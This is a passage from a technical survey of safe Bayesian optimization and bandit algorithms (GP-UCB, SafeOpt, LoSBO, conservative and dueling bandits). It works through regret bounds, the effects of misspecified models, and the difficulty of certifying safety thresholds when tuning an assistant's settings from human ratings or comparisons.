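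How fast γ grows depends on the kernel and on d, the number of settings the developer adjusts at once. Srinivas and colleagues show that it grows no faster than d log T for linear functions and (log T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel, which assumes a very smooth function. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, and their parameter ν sets the smoothness. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) improved the bound for these kernels to about T^(d/(2ν+d)).

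The regret bound also depends on how fast the multiplier β grows. If f is drawn from the Gaussian process, β grows only logarithmically and the regret is of order √(γT). If f is a fixed function with a bounded RKHS norm, as in SafeOpt's theorem, β grows like √γ and GP-UCB's bound becomes γ√T. (Neither case contains the other, because a function drawn from the process almost surely has an infinite norm.) With one dial and ν = 2.5, γ grows like T^(1/6) and γ√T like T^(2/3), so the average regret still goes to zero. With ten dials, γ grows like T^(2/3) and γ√T grows faster than T, so the bound is vacuous. Other algorithms also achieve √(γT) under the norm assumption.

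### What the threshold adds

GP-UCB's bound guarantees an average regret of at most η once T ≥ Cβ²γ/η². SafeOpt's waiting time has the same form, with an extra factor of N + 1 for N reachable options. SafeOpt's bound came to 370,000 trials in the earlier calculation, so GP-UCB's is about 9,000. The extra factor comes from the worst case, in which the safe set grows by one option at a time and SafeOpt has to reduce its uncertainty again after each addition. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller. GP-UCB's guarantee covers the average of all its trials, while SafeOpt's covers only the option it would recommend at the end.

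*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) gave the first sublinear regret bound for Gaussian process optimization in which every trial must be safe. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, handles an objective f and a separate safety function g, both drawn from Gaussian processes, and requires g(x) ≥ h at every trial. For the first T′ trials, it picks options at random from a starting set known to be safe. It then runs GP-UCB among the options whose lower confidence bound on g is at least h.

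The second phase has the usual regret only if the best option is already in the certified set when the phase begins. Suppose that option clears the threshold by a margin m. Its lower bound is at least g(x*) − 2βσ(x*), where σ now measures uncertainty about g, so the algorithm certifies it once 2βσ(x*) ≤ m. Random sampling shrinks σ² roughly in proportion to 1/T′, so the first phase has to last for about

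T′ = 8λβ² / (ρ m²)

trials, where ρ measures how much the starting options reveal about g elsewhere. The total regret is then

R_T ≤ D T′ + β_T √( C T γ_T )

where D is the largest difference in approval between any two options. The first term grows only logarithmically with T, so the average regret still goes to zero.

The margin, which is how far the best setting's expert score is above the threshold, has the largest effect on the length of the first phase. Suppose experts also score the assistant's advice from 1 to 5, with a threshold of 3, and β = 7. If the best setting has an expert score of 3.5, the standard deviation there has to fall to 0.036. If the score is 3.1, it has to fall to 0.007, and the first phase lasts 25 times as long. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), by the same researchers, shows the same pattern for linear functions. Regret is of order √T,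 up to logarithms, if the margin is positive and known, and the exploration phase gets longer as the margin shrinks.

A small margin is likely when changes that raise approval reduce safety. If users' ratings rise with agreeableness while the experts' score falls, the best permitted setting is the one where the experts' score is exactly 3, so its margin is zero. SGP-UCB deals with this by measuring regret against a different benchmark, the best option with g(x) ≥ h + m, where the developer chooses m. A smaller m gives a better benchmark but a longer first phase.

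SGP-UCB also needs a larger starting set than SafeOpt, which can begin with a single option. If the experts' score were a quadratic function of the dial, three distinct safe settings would be enough to determine it everywhere, even on the far side of an unsafe dip. This is how SGP-UCB can reach a separate safe region that SafeOpt cannot. With the squared exponential kernel, SGP-UCB needs many more starting options, and their number grows with T and, steeply, with the number of dials.

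Amani and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 100 options and 500 trials. SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt when the starting set was large, but did poorly when it was small. A version that skipped the first phase had almost linear regret because its safe set never grew enough. The researchers ended the first phase when the safe region had stopped growing for 20 trials, or after 100 trials at most, instead of using the T′ from their theorem. They acknowledge that loose constants make all the guarantees in this area hard to compare.

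### A budget instead of a threshold

Some developers might accept a few bad replies as long as users are not much worse off overall. Conservative bandits are algorithms for this case. They compare the learner's total reward with the total that an existing policy, the baseline, would have earned. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, require that at every round t

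(learner's total expected reward up to t) ≥ (1 − α) × (baseline's total up to t)

where α is the fraction the developer is willing to lose.

Suppose the current assistant earns an average rating of 3.6 and α = 0.1. Over 100 conversations it would earn 360 points, so the learner must earn at least 324, which allows a shortfall of 36. A setting with an average rating of 1.5 loses 2.1 points per conversation, so 17 of the 100 users could get replies from it without breaking the constraint. A threshold of 3 would rule out that setting entirely.

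Their algorithm, CLUCB, finds the option with the highest upper bound and checks whether the constraint would still hold if the true rewards were as low as the confidence set allows. If so, it tries the option; otherwise it uses the baseline. In the example, each baseline reply adds 0.36 points to the budget, and the worst possible rating, 1, is 2.6 points below the baseline. After seven baseline replies, CLUCB can therefore try any setting on the eighth user. It doesn't need to expand a safe set step by step, so it can jump over the dip at 0.7.

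The constraint adds little regret. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that CLUCB returns to the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. Its regret is that of the unconstrained algorithm, which is of order √T up to logarithms, plus a constant that rises as α falls. In simulations with 100 options, CLUCB never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. The basic version assumes that the baseline's rewards are known, and *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) defends this assumption by arguing that they can be estimated from historical data. A second version of CLUCB, which learns the baseline's rewards while it runs, has regret of the same order.

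The choice between a budget and a threshold depends on whether good replies to some users can make up for bad replies to others. They probably can if the bad replies are only mildly annoying, but they can't if the bad advice leads someone to stop a necessary medication.

### When the model is slightly wrong

All these bounds assume that f belongs to the class of functions the surrogate can represent. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, relax this. They suppose that some function f_B in the class, with norm at most B, satisfies

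|f(x) − f_B(x)| ≤ ε for every x

The true function may have a much larger norm or none at all. If approval jumps from 3.50 to 3.60 at some point on the dial, no smooth function matches it exactly, but the constant 3.55 is within ε = 0.05 everywhere. With many common kernels, raising B can make ε arbitrarily small for any continuous f, but it also widens the confidence bounds.

An error that is small everywhere does little harm by itself. If a proxy f̂ is within ε of f at every option, the option with the highest f̂ has true approval within 2ε of the best, or a tenth of a point when ε = 0.05. A reward model may not meet this condition. The loss can also be larger when the learner has to infer the function from noisy ratings, because its surrogate extrapolates from options the learner has tried to options it hasn't, which can magnify the error.

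The ordinary confidence bounds make no allowance for this, so Bogunovic and Krause replace βₜ with

βₜ + ε√t / √λ

The surrogate's mean is a weighted sum of ratings, each of which may differ from f_B by up to ε. Over t ratings, these errors form a vector of length at most ε√t. Even if they all push the mean at x in the same direction, they move it by at most ε√t σₜ(x)/√λ.

The correction is modest at a setting with many ratings. If all t ratings come from one setting and k(x, x) = 1, then σₜ² = λ/(λ + t) there, and the correction is slightly less than ε. It can be much larger at settings the learner has tried less. After 10,000 ratings with λ = 1 and ε = 0.05, a setting where σₜ is still 0.1 has a correction of 0.05 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.5 points, which is ten times ε.

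Their first algorithm, EC-GP-UCB, tries the setting with the highest enlarged upper bound. The earlier derivation goes through with the larger multiplier, so the regret gains the term

2ε√(T/λ) · Σ σₜ₋₁(xₜ)

The sum of standard deviations is at most of order √(Tγ), as before. Multiplying it by ε√T gives √γ·Tε. For a function with a bounded norm, total regret is therefore of order γ√T + √γ·Tε.

EC-GP-UCB requires a value for ε, which developers rarely know. Running ordinary GP-UCB instead breaks the proof, because the algorithm may seldom try settings near the best one, so the error there can stay large. Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm works in episodes that double in length. Within an episode it always tries the most uncertain remaining option, and at the end it discards options that look clearly worse than another. It may discard the best option, but they prove that one nearly as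 good survives each episode. Its regret is of the same order as EC-GP-UCB's, up to logarithmic factors, and it doesn't require ε. When the available options change with each user, they run several copies of EC-GP-UCB with different guesses for ε and drop any copy whose rewards are too low to be consistent with its own regret bound.

### Removing the factor √γ

The factor √γ can be large. With ten dials and a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, γ is about T^(2/3), leaving out constants. At T = 10,000, √γ is then about 22, so an error of 0.05 could add more than a full rating point of regret per trial.

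Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, remove this factor for a large class of kernels. The enlarged bound above is pessimistic because it lets an error at one end of the dial distort the estimate at the other. Their algorithm splits the options into regions and fits a separate surrogate in each, using only the ratings from that region. The correction then depends on the number of ratings in the region, N_A, and becomes ε√(N_A/λ). When a region has collected enough ratings, the algorithm splits it and fits new surrogates to the parts. The regret is of order

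√(γT) + Tε

up to logarithms. This improves the first term as well as the second.

The proof requires a kernel that depends only on the difference between two options, and it makes two further assumptions about the kernel in small regions. A kernel is built from basic patterns called eigenfunctions, each with a weight called an eigenvalue. The first assumption is that within a cube of side w, the i-th eigenvalue is at most a constant times w^α i^(−s), where α and s are positive numbers that depend on the kernel. Functions are therefore simpler in smaller cubes, and there is little left to learn in each one. The second assumption is that the eigenfunctions stay below a fixed bound in every such cube. Matérn kernels satisfy both assumptions, with α = 2ν.

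The algorithm splits a region of side w once it contains w^(−α) ratings. For a single dial of length 1 and ν = 2.5, a region of length ½ splits after 32 ratings and one of length ¼ after 1,024. A region of length ⅛ would need 32,768 ratings to split, so no region gets shorter than ⅛ in 10,000 trials. The developer still has to supply ε and a bound on the norm.

Without such assumptions, √γ cannot be removed in general. Maran and Szepesvári point to a known lower bound for linear functions with d features, a special case in which γ is roughly d. In high dimensions, many options can be nearly perpendicular to one another, so a linear function can give one option a value of about ε√d and stay within ε of zero at all the others. If the true value of the others is exactly zero, the linear model is never wrong by more than ε. But the learner observes only zeros until it happens to try the one good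 option, and it loses about ε√d on every trial until then.

### Why the regret stays linear

Even in the favourable case, the term Tε remains. Bogunovic and Krause prove that no algorithm can avoid it in general. To put their argument in rating points, suppose approval is 3.60 at every setting except one, where it is 3.65, and the ratings have no noise. A model that predicts 3.60 everywhere is valid with ε = 0.05. Since the dial has infinitely many settings, an algorithm has no chance of landing on the exceptional one, and every rating it sees is 3.60, which gives no clue to where the exception is. It loses 0.05 on every trial, or 500 points over 10,000 trials.

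The argument depends on having too many options to try. If the dial had only 101 positions, the developer could drop the kernel and estimate each position separately. This would require no smoothness assumption, and the regret would be of order √(101T), up to logarithms. That is about 1,000 points after 10,000 trials and 10,000 points after a million, when the term Tε alone would be 50,000. With enough ratings per option, using no model is better than using a slightly wrong one. A language model has far too many possible replies to estimate each one separately, so a system that optimizes over them has to generalize from the replies people have judged.

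### An example with 10,000 trials

The table shows the order of the average regret per trial under the two bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. It uses ε = 0.05 and holds γ fixed at 25, a plausible value for a smooth function of one variable after 10,000 trials. In each sum, the first number is the regret from learning and the second is the regret from the wrong model.

| Trials | Bogunovic and Krause: γ/√T + √γ·ε | Maran and Szepesvári: √(γ/T) + ε |
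|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 + 0.25 = 2.75 | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.275 | 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.055 |

After 10,000 trials, the total is about 5,000 points under the first bound and 1,000 under the second, compared with the unavoidable 500. The constants also matter. With λ = 1, the constant in Bogunovic and Krause's proof raises their model-error term from 0.25 to about 0.87 points per trial.

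The two regret terms are equal when T = γ/ε², which is 10,000 here. Beyond that, further ratings mostly reduce the smaller term, and the developer would gain more from a better model. But an error of 0.05 is hard to notice, because with noise of one point, it takes 400 ratings at a single setting to bring the standard error down to 0.05.

### Low regret with unsafe trials

Neither pair of researchers includes a safety threshold, so their algorithms choose from all the options. The correction for a wrong model makes EC-GP-UCB more likely to try uncertain options, because it raises the upper bound most where uncertainty is greatest. In the first example, setting 0.9 had a mean of 3.8 and σ = 0.6. If the surrogate had reached those values after 100 ratings, with λ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the correction would add 0.3 to the upper bound there and only 0.1 at setting 0.5, where σ = 0.2. The algorithm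 would then be more likely to choose 0.9, even though the lower bound there was already below 3.

The episode-based algorithm does not use the ratings until an episode ends. It starts with every option as a candidate and always picks the most uncertain one, so with a typical kernel it tries both ends of the dial within the first few trials. Some of the earliest users would therefore talk to an assistant that endorses whatever they say, and the regret bound would still hold.

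## When does a wrong model make the search unsafe?

SafeOpt tries only settings it has certified as safe, but its safety proof assumes that approval lies within the confidence bounds everywhere and changes no faster than the slope limit. If either assumption is false, SafeOpt can certify a setting whose approval is below the threshold, and the mistake may not become apparent until someone has received a reply produced with that setting.

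Suppose true approval is 4.2 at 0.30, then falls by 12 points per unit of the dial. The lower bound at 0.30 is 3.9, so with L = 6 SafeOpt certifies every setting up to 0.45. True approval at 0.45 is 4.2 − 12 × 0.15 = 2.4. With the correct limit, L = 12, SafeOpt would have stopped at 0.375, where approval is 3.3. It is also likely to try 0.45 soon, because settings at the edge of the safe set are uncertain and could expand it. Bad ratings would lower the surrogate's estimate, but SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set, so it could try 0.45 again.

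Errors in the confidence bounds are dangerous only when approval is below the lower bound, because SafeOpt may then certify a bad setting as safe. If approval is above the upper bound, SafeOpt may overlook a good setting, which harms nobody. Lower bounds end up too high when the developer picks β by a rule of thumb, understates the norm, chooses too smooth a kernel or underestimates the noise.

### Choosing β by rule of thumb

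Engineers rarely use the formulas for β because they give such wide bounds. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 for their drone, and Baumann and colleagues used 3 for their pendulum. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues wrote that every implementation they knew of used a shortcut like this, and Stenger and colleagues report that most applications still do.

To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings at random points. They fitted a Gaussian process to each data set with the correct kernel and noise level, then checked whether the bounds with β = 2 contained the whole function. The bounds failed in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is close to the largest possible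 for that average. The bounds must therefore have failed nearly every time for some functions and almost never for many others. A valid β would have been above 10, because its formula adds a term for noise to the norm.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with a slope limit 10% above the steepest slope they had measured. The table compares β = 2 with β computed from a valid formula with different values for the norm. Final performance is how far the recommended option's value is along the way from the threshold to the best value.

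| How the bounds were set | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm set to 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, norm set to 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm set to 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

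With β = 2, the worst function led to an unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The researchers chose this function because it had so many violations, but the test is fair because the theorem's limit on the failure rate applies to every function in the class, and a developer can't choose which function people's approval follows. With the norm understated as 2.5, the same function had 1,338 unsafe runs, although the guaranteed failure rate of 1% allows only about 100. The average over all the functions was 0.859%, so a developer who checked only the average would have thought the guarantee held.

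Unsafe runs were much rarer than failures of the bounds, presumably because many failures were in the harmless direction, were too small to cross the threshold or occurred where the search never went. The good record of these methods on robots is also compatible with an average of 4% of runs being unsafe, since ten runs in a row would then all be safe about two times in three. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, gives cautious behaviour but doesn't enforce a hard safety constraint. A developer also can't find a better β by raising it after each bad reply, because the method was supposed to prevent those replies.

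### Nobody knows the norm

The version with no unsafe runs, which Fiedler and colleagues call Real-β-SafeOpt, is ordinary SafeOpt with a multiplier that a computer can evaluate from the data:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √( log det(I + λ⁻¹Kₜ) + 2 log(1/δ) )

Here B is an upper limit on the norm. Half of the log determinant is the information gained from the actual trials, and it replaces γ, the most that could have been gained from any trials. In the earlier example, with a norm of 2, noise of one point and γ = 5, β was 6.2. If the actual trials had provided 2 units of information, this formula would give about 5.2, though β can never be lower than B.

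The user therefore has to supply B, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody currently knows how to derive it from realistic knowledge of a problem. Mathematicians can express the norm as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid wiggles, or as a weighted sum over the kernel's basic patterns. These descriptions help intuition but don't turn a belief such as "approval changes gradually" into a number. Other formulas use the function's values at finitely many points, but they give only lower limits on the norm, because a narrow dip between two settings raises the norm without affecting the rating at either one. Many other kernel methods avoid this problem because they only need the norm to be finite.

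A very high B is safe, but it can stall the search at the start. The lower bound at 0.30 has to rise above 3 before SafeOpt can certify any neighbouring point. If the average rating there is 4.2, βσ has to be below 1.2, which takes about 26 ratings at 0.30 when β = 6.2. If the developer raises B from 2 to 20, β rises to about 24, and the same step takes about 400 ratings. In the experiments above, 30% of runs never started exploring even with the correct norm, and doubling the norm raised this to 68%.

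### A kernel that is too smooth

A kernel's length scale is the distance over which the surrogate models approval as similar. If the length scale is too long, a good rating at 0.45 counts as strong evidence about 0.60, and the surrogate's standard deviation at 0.60 is too small.

Changing the length scale also changes the norm. Under a squared exponential kernel, a bump a quarter as wide as the kernel has an infinite norm, so no value of B is large enough to cover it. Matérn kernels limit the increase. With ν = 1.5, a length scale four times too long multiplies the norm by at most eight.

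Fiedler and colleagues tested this second case and gave the algorithm the norm that was correct for the original length scale. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, because the worst function can't have a lower violation rate than the average, but either is roughly ten times the guaranteed limit of 1%. Choosing the wrong family of kernel mattered less. When they fitted a squared exponential kernel to functions from a Matérn kernel, with the correct length scale, the search performed about as well as before.

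Many learners re-estimate the length scale as data come in. This is risky early in a safe search, when all the ratings come from one small region. Approval may be nearly flat there but steep just outside, so the learner may infer a length scale that is too long. Stenger and colleagues cite a hardware study that reported safety violations caused by wrong kernel settings, and they note that many safe searches now fix these settings in advance. They also point out that it isn't always clear how to choose the settings for an unknown function.

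An overly smooth kernel is especially harmful when the bad outcomes are concentrated in a few cases. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues, 2026) studies designs whose loss depends on conditions the user can't control, and looks for the design with the lowest average loss in the worst cases. In the paper's illustration, some designs do very badly in a narrow range of conditions. A surrogate with a length scale of 0.04 across conditions captures this, but a length scale of 3 smooths it away and leads to the choice of one of the worst designs. An assistant whose advice is good for almost everyone but terrible for people on one particular medication would pose the same problem.

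Their algorithm keeps a list of candidate models and drops any candidate whose total prediction error is larger than noise and its own confidence bounds can explain. If one candidate is correct, the regret is of the same order as the number of candidates times the regret of a learner that knew the right model. The algorithm doesn't restrict its trials to safe options, but a developer could adapt the idea by certifying only the settings that every remaining candidate certifies. However, ratings can only rule out candidates whose bounds are too narrow. A candidate with a very short length scale has wide bounds nearly everywhere, so it would stay on the list and the search could expand only as fast as that candidate allows.

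Bogunovic and Krause use wider bounds to limit regret. These bounds could also make the certificate valid again if the developer knew ε, the largest error of the best available model, and subtracted a further ε from the lower bound.

### The wrong kind of noise

Standard confidence bounds assume that the noise averages zero and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with known standard deviation R. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* describes a simulation in which the noise was larger and extreme errors were more common than assumed, and a standard safe method tried unsafe options. However, the method used R = 0.00001, while the actual noise had a standard deviation of about 0.22 times the setting being tested. Understating the noise this badly might have caused the violations even without extreme errors.

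Instead of relying on R, the proposed repair simulates the noise many times before each trial and takes the largest simulated error as its limit. With the settings used in the experiments (a 10% chance that the noise exceeds the limit, and 99.9% confidence in that figure), it needs 71 samples for the first trial and 158 for the hundredth. The user must still know the norm and be able to sample from the true noise. There is no general proof that the search finishes.

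For ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, bias is a bigger worry than extreme errors, because any noise confined to a four-point range meets the standard assumption with R = 2. If the people who rate setting 0.45 happen to be lenient, their average may be half a point too high, and more ratings from the same people will only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A developer could check for this bias by asking a new random sample of users to rate a setting already known to be safe.

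### Certifying from slope and noise alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose taking the surrogate out of the safety test altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), adds a setting x to the safe set after a trial at xₜ if

yₜ − E − L |x − xₜ| ≥ h

where yₜ is the reading and E is the largest possible error in it. The proof takes two steps. True approval at xₜ is at least yₜ − E, because the noise can't exceed E. Approval at x is lower than that at xₜ by at most L |x − xₜ|, so it is at least the left-hand side, which is at least h. Since the search starts from safe settings and adds only safe ones, every trial is safe. This holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

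The search still uses the surrogate to choose which certified setting to try next. A poor surrogate can waste trials but can't make them unsafe, so the user can adjust β even during the search. In the experiments, LoSBO had no safety violations, and only 0.018% of its runs never started exploring. Its final performance was 90.90%, higher than that of any SafeOpt version in the table. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it finds the best reachable option, and they suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases.

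Readings in most of these tests were off by at most 0.01, but human ratings are far noisier. At a setting where f = 3, an enthusiastic user can give a 5, so the noise bound E must be at least 2. Even a rating of 5 then gives a lower bound of only 3, which is too low to certify any other setting as safe, so LoSBO would never leave the starting set if it used individual ratings.

The developer would have to average many ratings per trial. If the ratings are independent, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value) implies that with about 615 ratings, the average has at most a 0.001 probability of exceeding f by more than 0.3. An average of 4.2 at setting 0.30 would then certify settings up to 0.45, as before. Over fifty such trials, the chance of any error this large would be at most 5%. The guarantee is again probabilistic and requires about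 30,000 ratings, but it doesn't involve a norm or a kernel.

LoSBO still depends on L. If the true slope is 12 and the developer has set L to 6, LoSBO certifies 0.45, just as SafeOpt did, even though approval there is still 2.4. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating the slope from a simulation or a sensitivity analysis. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating it from trials on the real system, because those trials would themselves have to be safe.

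### Accepting a fixed share of unsafe trials

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, make no assumption about the shape of the safety function. In exchange, the developer has to accept some unsafe trials. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, widens the bounds after an unsafe trial and narrows them after a safe one, using a running score b:

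bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + s (uₜ − q)

Here uₜ is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, s is a step size, and q is slightly less than the share of unsafe trials the developer will tolerate. The multiplier β is set so that a normal variable falls within β standard deviations of its mean with probability b. A score of b = 0.9 gives β = 1.64, and a score of 0.99 gives 2.58. Once the score reaches 1, β is infinite and the method can use only the starting set.

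Suppose the developer plans 1,000 trials, tolerates 5% unsafe ones, sets s = 0.5 and starts with a score of 0.9. The method's formula gives q ≈ 0.049. A single unsafe trial raises the score to about 1.38, and the next 16 trials must come from the starting set to bring it back below 1. Because those trials are safe, the score never exceeds about 1.48. The number of unsafe trials is therefore at most (1.48 − 0.9)/0.5 + 49, or about 50, for any function.

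The adjustment also loosens the bounds during a long run of safe trials. After 37 in a row, the score falls from 0.9 to zero, and β falls to zero with it. The method then certifies any setting whose estimated approval is at least 3, with no margin for error, until an unsafe trial tightens the bounds again.

The theorem limits how many trials are unsafe but not how unsafe they are, so a setting with an approval of 1.2 counts the same as one with 2.9. The conservative bandits discussed earlier limit the total loss instead. The basic version also has to learn after every trial whether f(x) was below the threshold, which one person's rating can't establish. Zhang and colleagues' second version handles noisy feedback. It requires a known bound on how often the noise reaches a given size, and it keeps the share of unsafe trials within the limit with a probability the developer chooses.

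### Simulating whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* replaces the norm and the slope limit with a distribution over functions. The algorithm draws many random functions, subtracts simulated noise from the readings so far, and adjusts each function to fit the result. The lowest and highest simulated values at each setting become the confidence bounds. The functions can have jumps if the distribution includes them. In an example with 1,000 settings, the basic theorem requires 21,338 simulated functions. A refinement that counts how many functions touch the bounds needed 674 for the final bounds and 1,877 in total.

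The guarantee assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and the researchers leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work. The guarantee also applies to each trial separately, and with their settings each trial is safe with a probability of at least 90%. If trials failed independently 10% of the time, only about 12% of 20-trial runs would have no violations. Their 20-trial run on a real pendulum had none, so the bounds were probably much more cautious than the theorem requires.

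Averaging over functions can hide a high failure rate on one of them. In the SafeOpt experiments, the average failure rate was low, but one function failed in 13% of runs. This matters because a developer faces only one approval function, which may be unusual.

### What can anyone check about human approval?

The slope limit is the easiest of these assumptions to understand, but it fails if the search is over the text of replies. "Stop the tablets if you feel dizzy" and "Don't stop the tablets if you feel dizzy" differ by one word. Suppose informed users would rate one of them 1.2 and the other 4.4. If distance is the number of changed words, L has to be at least 3.2 points per word. On a scale from 1 to 5, no reply can be more than 2 points above the threshold of 3, so the search could move from even a perfect reply only if L were 2 or less, which is too low for this pair.

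The developer could instead measure distance with a neural network that places replies with similar meanings close together. Reversing the advice in a reply might then count as a large move. But the slope limit would depend on how well the network had learned to separate replies that give opposite advice, and nobody could check that it always does so.

A dial is easier to handle because its approval is an average over many replies, so it needn't jump when a single reply does. The developer can also establish one slope limit without asking anybody. If moving the dial changes the reply for at most 22% of users, the average rating can't fall by more than 0.22 × 4 = 0.88 points, because no single rating can change by more than 4. A setting with a margin of 0.9 would therefore certify the new one. The developer can estimate how much the replies change from the assistant's own output probabilities.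 But many assistants would rephrase nearly every reply when the dial moves, which would make this limit too loose to certify any new setting.

A norm is much harder to check, since the developer can learn from ratings that a proposed limit is too low but never that it is high enough. A distribution over approval functions is somewhat easier to check, because the developer could compare it with the approval curves of earlier assistants. If the simulated bounds had contained all of 20 earlier curves, and the new curve were a random draw from the same population, the developer could be 95% confident that the bounds hold at least 86% of the time. But this check requires ratings from the unsafe parts of those earlier curves, and a new assistant may not resemble the old ones.

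SAFE-BOCP avoids these questions about shape, but it needs a reliable verdict on each trial and a starting set that is safe. Both depend on what the developer asks people. Given the wording effects that Kanwal and Tran review, users might rate setting 0.30 at 4.2 when asked how satisfied they are and at 2.7 when asked whether a friend should follow the advice. The starting set would then be safe under the first question but unsafe under the second, and SAFE-BOCP would still be limited to that set whenever its score reached 1.

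## What changes when people only say which of two options they prefer?

The safety tests described so far all need feedback on a single option, such as a rating or a judgment that a trial was unsafe. In arrangement (b), people see two options and say only which one they prefer. These answers are sufficient to find the best option, but they don't show whether any option is good enough.

### Why comparisons cannot certify a threshold

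Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their utilities. If two settings have utilities 0 and 1, people prefer the better one 73% of the time, the same as if the utilities were 5 and 6. Both settings fall below a threshold of 3 in the first case and above it in the second, but no number of comparisons between them can distinguish the two cases.

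SafeOpt needs a lower bound on f(x) itself, so it cannot certify any point as safe from comparisons alone. A limit on the norm doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example, a norm of 2 measured from the middle of the scale implies only that approval lies between 1 and 5.

Knowing the ends of the rating scale helps a little. Suppose utilities are measured in rating points from 1 to 5, the threshold is 3, and comparisons show that setting A is at least 2 points better than setting B. Since B can't be below 1, A must be at least 3. But A can't be above 5, so B is at most 3. The only comparisons that could certify A would therefore give someone a reply from a setting at or below the threshold.

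A better solution is to compare new settings with one whose approval is already known, such as x = 0.4, which has an approval of 3.6. The developer would also have to convert utilities into rating points. If a second known setting, with an approval of 4.2, beats the first 77% of the time, their utilities differ by 1.2 while their ratings differ by 0.6, so one rating point equals two units of utility. A new setting with a utility one unit below that of x = 0.4 would then have an approval of about 3.1. This works only if utility increases linearly with approval.

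### Finding the best option from comparisons

A developer who only wants the best setting loses surprisingly little by using comparisons. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, prove a regret bound of the same order as the best ones for ratings. Their learner shows a pair of settings in each trial and observes which one the user prefers. Its regret for that trial is

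½ [ P(x* preferred to x) + P(x* preferred to x′) − 1 ]

where x* is the best setting and x and x′ are the two shown. If the best setting would beat them 73% and 60% of the time, the regret is 0.165.

The surrogate now models differences in utility. It uses a kernel on pairs of settings, built from the ordinary kernel k:

k₂((x, x′), (z, z′)) = k(x, z) + k(x′, z′) − k(x, z′) − k(x′, z)

A setting compared with itself has zero variance under this kernel because each copy is known to have a 50% chance of being preferred. The surrogate's mean has no exact formula when the answers are yes-or-no, so a computer finds the utilities that best fit the answers, with a penalty on the norm.

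The algorithm, MR-LPF, works in rounds. Within a round, it always shows the pair of remaining settings whose difference is most uncertain. At the end of the round, it discards any setting that is very likely to lose to another more than half the time. With 10,000 comparisons planned, the first round has 100, the second 1,000 and the third 3,163. The algorithm chooses each round's pairs without using that round's answers, which allows a tighter confidence bound.

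The regret is of order √(γT), up to logarithms. Kayal and colleagues compare this with a 2024 bound by Pásztor and colleagues, which is of order

γ√T / κ²

where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible differences in utility. (Kayal and colleagues use κ for the inverse of this slope.) If utilities span 4 units, κ is about 0.018 and 1/κ² is about 3,200. If they span 10 units, 1/κ alone exceeds 22,000.

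The slope matters because a comparison gives little information when almost everyone would choose the same setting. Suppose a unit of utility equals one rating point and each rating has noise of one point. If two settings are equally good, one comparison carries half as much information about their difference as one rating of each. If they differ by 4 points, almost everyone chooses the better one, and a comparison carries about a twenty-eighth as much information as the two ratings. MR-LPF discards poor settings early, so most of its comparisons are between settings of similar quality, where the curve is steep. This is how the proof removes κ from the leading term.

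The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the kernel is known, and that the norm has a known limit. The bound holds only once T is large enough. For Matérn kernels, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option matches a known lower bound for ratings, up to logarithmic factors. Kayal and colleagues treat this match as informal because the lower bound assumes a different kind of noise.

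MR-LPF had lower regret than the algorithm of Pásztor and colleagues in a test on Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants by 20 users. The test used the users' ratings from 1 to 5 as utilities, so it does not show how people would answer if asked to compare two restaurants.

MR-LPF has no safety constraint. In the first round it has not yet ruled out any settings, so an early user could easily get one reply that contradicts everything and another that endorses everything.

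### Keeping the better option close to a baseline

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, propose a safety constraint that a learner can enforce using comparisons. A dueling bandit is a learner that picks two options in each round and observes only which one wins. The constraint compares its choices with those of a trusted baseline, such as the current assistant, and measures every option by its chance of beating the best one available:

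s(x) = p( f(x) − f(x*) )

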